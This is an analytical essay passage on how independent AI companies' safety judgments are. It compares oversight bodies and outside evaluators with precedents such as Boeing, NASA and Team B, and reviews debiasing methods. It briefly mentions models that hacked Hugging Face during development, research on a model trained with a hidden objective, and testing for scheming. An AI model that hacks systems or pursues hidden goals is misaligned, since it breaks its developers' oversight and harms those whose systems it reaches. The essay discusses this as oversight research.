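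The new arrangement didn't stop the launch, but it made the disagreement public and left one identifiable person responsible for the decision. Its effect on safety is harder to judge. NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but there would have been an 80 percent chance of that even if each flight had carried a 1 percent risk of losing the crew. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement can't be attributed solely to the technical authority.

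### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly. Under a program that the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

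In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A House of Representatives committee published the figures in 2020 as part of its investigation of two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The committee also found that some of the employees had raised safety concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA.

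The survey doesn't show how many approvals were wrong, and the FAA's own engineers might have missed the same problems. The FAA also didn't always use its independence. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees and barred managers from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still influence these employees' pay and their place on furlough lists.

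AI companies do most of their own safety testing because few outsiders have the necessary skills and access, which is much the same reason that Boeing's employees certify aircraft. But AI companies have gone further than Boeing in judging their own work, because in most cases no regulator has to approve the results.

### Five parts of independence

Independent judges differ in who appoints them, who pays them, what evidence they see, what they can publish, and whether they can stop the project. These can vary separately. Boeing's certifiers had excellent access to evidence and could withhold approval, but Boeing appointed and paid them. The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the plants no longer chose or paid them, although they still couldn't close a plant themselves. NASA's head of safety could object in public but not prevent the launch.

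The table gives a rough score for the main arrangements that apply to AI companies.

| Arrangement | Appointed by someone outside the company? | Free of the company's money? | Sees the evidence? | Can publish? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
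| Internal audit | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| METR's review in spring 2026 | No | Mostly | Partly | Only with consent | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic since October 2026 | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Accenture's team inside Anthropic | No | No | Mostly | Unsettled | No |
| European Union regulators | Yes | Yes | On request | Partly | Yes |
| California regulators under SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

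The bodies with the power to stop a release depend largely on the company for their evidence, and the evaluators with the best access lack that power.

### Boards and trusts

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. According to the company's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

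The Trust has little direct influence on most safety judgments and seldom has to approve a decision itself. It chooses directors, who oversee the chief executive, who approves the release. An outside review would give the Trust evidence from outside management, but the Trust didn't request one for the August 2026 risk report.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act more directly, by ordering the company to add safeguards or halt a release. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed this power in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not to sit on the company's board. But the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company after that year's reorganization, so it benefits financially when the company's value rises.

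Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release. It may have done so quietly, or managers may have fixed problems because they knew it could block a model. The revolt of 2023 gives some reason to doubt how much the committee's power would count in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week. A committee that blocked an important model might face similar pressure.

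### Internal audit

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defense". The teams that take risks manage them day to day, a separate risk staff sets limits and challenges those teams, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team challenges the people who run the tests, but its criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

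Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors could examine a model, the systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest, because users find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay useful longer. Major models were appearing about every 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover roughly three of them.

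An audit of the surrounding systems might have caught Anthropic's worst known lapse of this kind, when its safety filters were off for contractors for eleven months. An auditor could have found the problem by sending a forbidden request through a contractor's account and checking whether the filter blocked it. This test required no view about whether AI is likely to destroy humanity.

WorldCom shows that internal auditors can succeed where outsiders fail. Arthur Andersen had approved the company's accounts, but in 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit, found that WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars in expenses as investments. When the finance chief asked her to postpone the work, she continued and took her findings to the board's audit committee. Her team had better access than Andersen and could report to the board without going through the executive responsible.

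The banking crisis is a less encouraging precedent. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defense had given banks a false sense of security. The boundaries between the lines had blurred, and staff who earned revenue had much higher status than those who checked them. At an AI company, the people who build the most capable models could easily have the same advantage in status.

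### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR identified the flaws in the staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it worked on terms that favored the company. METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. The review began on March 6, about a month after Anthropic had released the model. That was too late to affect the release, though the review could still correct the public argument.

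The same spring, METR ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic allowed much more outside access that autumn, but the public saw less of the evidence. Between August and October it gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, although Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try those models. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's assessment. It made extensive redactions, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants AI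 to develop more slowly, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

METR was still free to disagree with the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, while the public text had said only that the figure was below 2. Readers could not have learned this without a reviewer who saw the private version.

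### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. Anthropic gave up its right to veto their findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

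Evaluators inside a company can see problems that testing a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the models that hacked Hugging Face did so during development, well before a final version would have gone to outside testers. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, the Hugging Face example supports the argument well.

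Dario Amodei compared these teams to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those supervisors have had mixed results. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks and found a culture of deference to them. One employee told him of seeing supervisors captured by the banks within three weeks of starting the job. People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to like them and adopt their assumptions, especially if both groups fear less careful rivals.

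Official, outside supervisors can also reach consistently different conclusions about the same institution, depending on who employs them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners who took turns inspecting the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. Differences between banks don't explain the result, because the banks couldn't choose whose turn it was. State examiners may have been more lenient because they worried more about the local economy or had fewer resources.

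Bank supervisors also have legal powers that METR lacks. SE Gyges, a blogger who writes about AI, makes this point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An evaluator who knows it could lose access has a reason to avoid an unnecessarily harsh report, much as auditors in Gujarat did while plants could replace them. The pressure may be slight while the evaluator thinks the risk is low, and would be greatest if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop training its most valuable model.

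### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for its evaluations and research. Losing this support would hurt its work, but the companies it assesses don't pay its salaries.

Anthropic's other large partnership is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the testing. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better.

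Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success because it makes money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's payments may hardly matter to its total revenue, but Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business leading the work at Anthropic, could still come to depend on them. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem with Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000. That was well under 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was by far the most important client of the Houston office that audited it.

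The Gujarat trial suggests a better design. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign an evaluator to each company, set the fee and have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the work. The second evaluator could work under the same secrecy as the first, so companies wouldn't have to publish sensitive evidence for someone to check it. The main difficulty is the shortage of qualified evaluators. If there were only three or four, a company could make a good guess at which one it would get, and the evaluators would have good reason not to embarrass each other.

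### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI companies' safety judgments. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI by demanding documents, evaluating models and, if necessary, restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. Its officials don't approve models before release, so they will probably restrict or withdraw one only after something has worried them.

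Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, although Meta refused. Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find anyone suitable. The company chooses the evaluator. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must also make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board. An internal audit team could do this, but the code doesn't require one.

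California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Publishing a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be a violation, so the law may do more to discourage misleading documents than lenient safety decisions.

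### What outsiders don't know

An independent judge may be less biased than an insider but also less well informed. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. In the spring, METR's reviewers thought this was probably right but acknowledged that they lacked the expertise to investigate it closely. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, as another evaluator.

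In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Four teams provide only weak statistical evidence, but the result fits the view that a clever outsider with poor access may easily miss what one with better access would find.

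Better access makes it harder for others to check the evaluators. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and thinks a careful reader could judge the resulting report about as well as its authors could. A reader couldn't judge the November assessment of Anthropic that well, because so much of the evidence is missing.

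An evaluator's findings also need to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give them too little weight. Neither METR review is known to have changed a decision to train or release a model. In both, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so the reviews don't show what the company would do if an evaluator told it to stop.

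### Shared beliefs

Many people who evaluate AI companies entered the field for the same reasons as the companies' safety staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

These connections could make METR too trusting of Anthropic's staff and could also lead both groups to exaggerate the same dangers. Suppose an insider and an outsider are equally accurate but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, they count as about 1.3 independent judges, so the outsider adds only a third as much as a fully independent one would.

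METR criticized both risk reports, which suggests that it adds more than a friendly second opinion. But evaluators from insurance, aviation or the military might ask questions that neither METR nor Anthropic would think of.

### Team B

In 1976, the US Central Intelligence Agency let outsiders check its estimates of Soviet military power. Critics thought the agency's analysts were too relaxed about the Soviet threat, and its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to give panels of outside experts the same secret evidence. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategy under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

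The organizers chose the panel's members largely because they already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. The panel concluded that the agency had badly underestimated the threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway.

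Team B had access to the evidence, and its members didn't depend on the CIA for their careers. The exercise failed mainly because its organizers picked people with one point of view. A Senate committee criticized this choice in 1978. Some of Team B's criticisms of the CIA's methods were reasonable, and the agency had its own record of mistakes, but Team B's bias was probably larger than any bias at the agency.

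Governments could repeat this mistake with AI by appointing evaluators who are independent of the company but have already made up their minds. An administration that wanted to slow a company down could appoint people who were certain that its models were dangerous, and one that disliked regulation could appoint people who thought the danger was imaginary.

An outside body could adapt the hidden-goal experiment to test evaluators for bias in either direction. Before a review, it could give candidates several models, some with a planted flaw, without telling them which. An evaluator who missed most of the flaws would be too lenient or not skilled enough, and one who reported serious flaws in the sound models would be too quick to see danger. The test would work best for flaws that people already know how to plant, and evaluators who passed could still misjudge a danger that nobody had thought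 of.

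## Whether advocates can be made better judges

Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and most have no power to stop a release, so people inside AI companies will keep making most safety judgments for now. Researchers have tested several ways to change how people with a stake in the outcome make judgments. Some commit people to a standard before they see the results, while others make them look for objections or keep a record of how often they were right.

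### Choosing the main result in advance

A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, from deaths to blood pressure, and researchers who pick the main one after seeing the results can often find one they like. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is about 40 percent. To prevent this, researchers now declare their main outcome in a public registry beforehand.

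*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found that the treatment improved the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only 2 (8 percent) found an improvement.

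Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their researchers had been free to present that benefit as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials, or 56 percent, could have reported success, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

Registration began for all these trials at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

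Many early trials also had easier targets, such as lower blood pressure or wider arteries, but this doesn't explain the decline. By a rough count of the trials that measured illness or death, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterward. Kaplan and Irvin thought registration was the most likely explanation of those they had examined, but said their data could not show that it caused the decline.

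Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials had mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89 percent of unregistered trials reported favorable findings, compared with 64 percent of registered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered cancer drug trials favored the new drug as often as unregistered ones. Results also differed by funding. Among the registered trials in *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases*, 55 percent of those with industry funding met their goal, compared with 25 percent of the rest.

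An AI company could publish, before testing a model, the score that would count as crossing a threshold. That would stop staff from choosing their evidence after seeing it. But publishing the score wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the result.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to commit itself in advance both to safety standards and to what it would do if it could not meet them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training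 of more powerful models".

Anthropic says the policy led staff to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, which the third level required. But Anthropic could meet that requirement alone and at reasonable cost. It had left the later levels largely undefined, so it had promised to pause without deciding exactly what would trigger a pause.

After three revisions, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. One reason it gave was that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so staff could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available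 before they finish.

Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that some safeguards were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Openly dropping the promise was at least more honest than defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, which Anthropic could have done but thought would betray the policy's purpose.

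Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind. Anthropic already had rivals when it committed to the restrictions in 2023. It says it had hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time its models reached the higher levels.

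Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to act on it, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a narrower promise. The company will delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes some sense under the earlier formula for delays, because a delay is most likely to reduce total risk when the company is unlikely to lose the lead. But it also means that the promise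 applies mainly when Anthropic would sacrifice little by keeping it, and Anthropic judges the size of its own lead.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. It publishes a log of the changes, which can't prevent it from changing a standard but does let critics see that it has. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening.

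### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a standard that depends less on staff impressions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

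loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

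Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 but did not name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for violations (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

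A number makes it harder for staff to argue that a model is less capable than it looks. But someone must still decide whether the company understands the model well enough to proceed. Unless the milestone is very precise, advocates would have as much discretion in that decision as they had before in judging capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which partly answers Shaya Zarkesh's complaint that the company had barely acknowledged a rival's gesture. But he objected that loss measures only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes two further objections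 from Anthropic, that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Good evidence supports the point about reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a fixed perplexity, open-weight models still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

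Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favor the proposal, preferably with a third party applying it, because they think slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none.

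Kaplan's objections are sound, but as Zarkesh warned, such objections can also help a company keep its lead. A good test of Anthropic's or OpenAI's sincerity would be whether the company accepts a limit that its own next model would exceed.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Other methods try to improve the discussion without changing the standard. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem, in which a team about to start a project imagines that it has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. People who would hesitate to criticize a colleague's plan can do so without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure.

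Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic, using a premortem, an ordinary critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons alone, or no special method. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

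The researchers didn't measure whether the premortem made anyone's judgment more accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and a premortem might make a team that already exaggerates danger less accurate. Klein has also written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 1989 experiment he cited measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

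A premortem takes so little effort that an AI company would lose little by trying one before each release. It would probably work best on practical failures. Staff who imagined that someone had misused a model through a contractor's account might have asked how they would know if the filters were off. But nobody has to act on the answers, and a team that has already announced a launch date can list its worries and then go ahead.

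### Appointed critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred choice. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared such critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the critic's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the appointed critics.

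Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They had 201 employees and managers make decisions in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Groups usually looked for information that supported their preference, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than an appointed devil's advocate.

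Colleagues can dismiss a critic who is only playing a part more easily than one who sincerely disagrees, and the role-player can stop objecting when the meeting ends. The value of Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team therefore probably depends on whether its members really doubt the assessments they criticize. A company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can assign the review to employees who had already recorded doubts about the release. If the doubters kept leaving, it would run out of such reviewers.

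### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tried to correct the bias they had found among bargainers in the Texas motorcycle lawsuit. They had some participants list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. This reduced the average difference between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent.

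Some similar methods didn't work. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reports that telling people about the bias had no effect on the gap, apparently because they expected only their opponent to have it. Writing an essay in favor of the other side didn't help either. The debaters also kept their bias after hearing an hour of opposing arguments, so people may need to find the faults in their case for themselves.

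The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Hippel and Hoeppner found a much weaker bias when they repeated the original bargaining experiment. Still, an AI company could easily use the method. The people who draft a risk report could list the three facts most damaging to their conclusion before anyone else reads the report.

The bargainers' lists were private and committed them to nothing. An AI company's list could end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, so its lawyers might want it to mention only minor faults. TEPCO's managers similarly feared that new protection would make the plant look unsafe. Keeping the list internal would reduce this pressure, but outsiders could not tell whether its writers had taken the exercise seriously.

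### Keeping score of forecasts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose an engineer who wants to launch a model and a tester who has doubts both forecast five incidents for its first month.

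| Possible incident | Engineer | Tester | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders break a safeguard | 10% | 60% | Yes |
| A monitoring log fails for a day | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| The model deletes a customer's files | 20% | 50% | No |
| The model reaches a website it should not | 5% | 20% | No |
| A flaw forces the company to withdraw the model | 5% | 30% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.33** | **0.18** | |

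The engineer did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time, almost entirely because of the two incidents that happened. On the three that didn't happen, the engineer did much better, with a score of 0.015 against 0.127. So an optimist can look like the better judge while nothing goes wrong, as NASA's managers did before Challenger. Five forecasts are also far too few to compare two people fairly.

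The score rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But this incentive works only if people care more about their score than about the decision their forecast will influence. An employee with a lot of company stock might accept a bad score to get a launch approved.

Most evidence that scored practice improves judgment comes from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and conflicts, and regularly saw their Brier scores. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training in probability improved scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. The researchers assigned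 the training at random, so it very probably caused the improvement. But the volunteers had no stake in the events they forecast, so the shrinking optimism of Google's traders is better evidence that feedback can help people judge their own company.

Skill at forecasting catastrophes remains hard to measure. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent per model, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent, it would take about 2,000 such forecasts to tell reliably which of them was better. Accuracy on smaller events may not show who is better at forecasting catastrophes either. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the typical AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical forecaster with an excellent record on other subjects gave 0.38 percent.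 Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. When the institute later scored their short-term forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress.

### Answering to someone

Companies often respond to a bad decision by making people more accountable. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that most kinds of accountability don't make people think better. People tend to adopt their audience's view if they know what it wants, and to defend a decision they have already made if they then learn they must justify it.

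Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for an explanation, and more concerned with how people reasoned than with what they concluded. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, people who expected to justify their predictions about strangers' personalities were more accurate and less overconfident, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so.

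Later work complicates the advice to judge people by their reasoning. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Over ten months, those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, but those who had to explain their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters learned their results promptly and often, so the advantage of judging people by results may not carry over to catastrophic AI risk.

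AI companies rarely meet the condition that staff not know their audience's views. Anthropic's staff know what Dario Amodei thinks about falling behind, and METR's opinions are public, so they could tailor an argument to either. A company could instead tell staff, before testing starts, that they will explain their reasoning to a specialist it will later pick at random from a group with varied views.

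### Which methods hold up under pressure

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgment. The last column is less certain, because hardly any of the experiments involved a decision in which people had much to lose.

| Method | Strength of evidence | If the answer could stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts | Good: large randomized tournaments lasting years | Fairly robust, if staff can't choose the questions |
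| The right kind of accountability | Good: many experiments, mostly in laboratories | Weak if staff know what the boss wants |
| Listing one's own weaknesses | Fair: a large effect in one experiment | Weak if others may use the list against the company |
| Sincere dissent | Fair: several small experiments | Depends on whether doubters stay and have power |
| Fixing criteria in advance | Mixed: mostly before-and-after comparisons | Strong only if the judges can't change the criteria |
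| Premortem | Weak: one test of confidence, not accuracy | Weak: easy to ignore |
| Appointed devil's advocate | Weak: less effective than sincere dissent | Weak: easy to discount |

If a result could stop an important launch, fixed criteria move to the top of the ranking, provided that outsiders control them. A company that must ask a regulator or its competitors to relax a limit can't quietly reinterpret it. Scored forecasts come next, because staff can't dispute that an incident happened, although the company can ignore its best forecasters. The other methods mostly help people who already want to find the truth. Anthropic's promise to pause was, as written, stronger than any of these methods, but the company could withdraw it.
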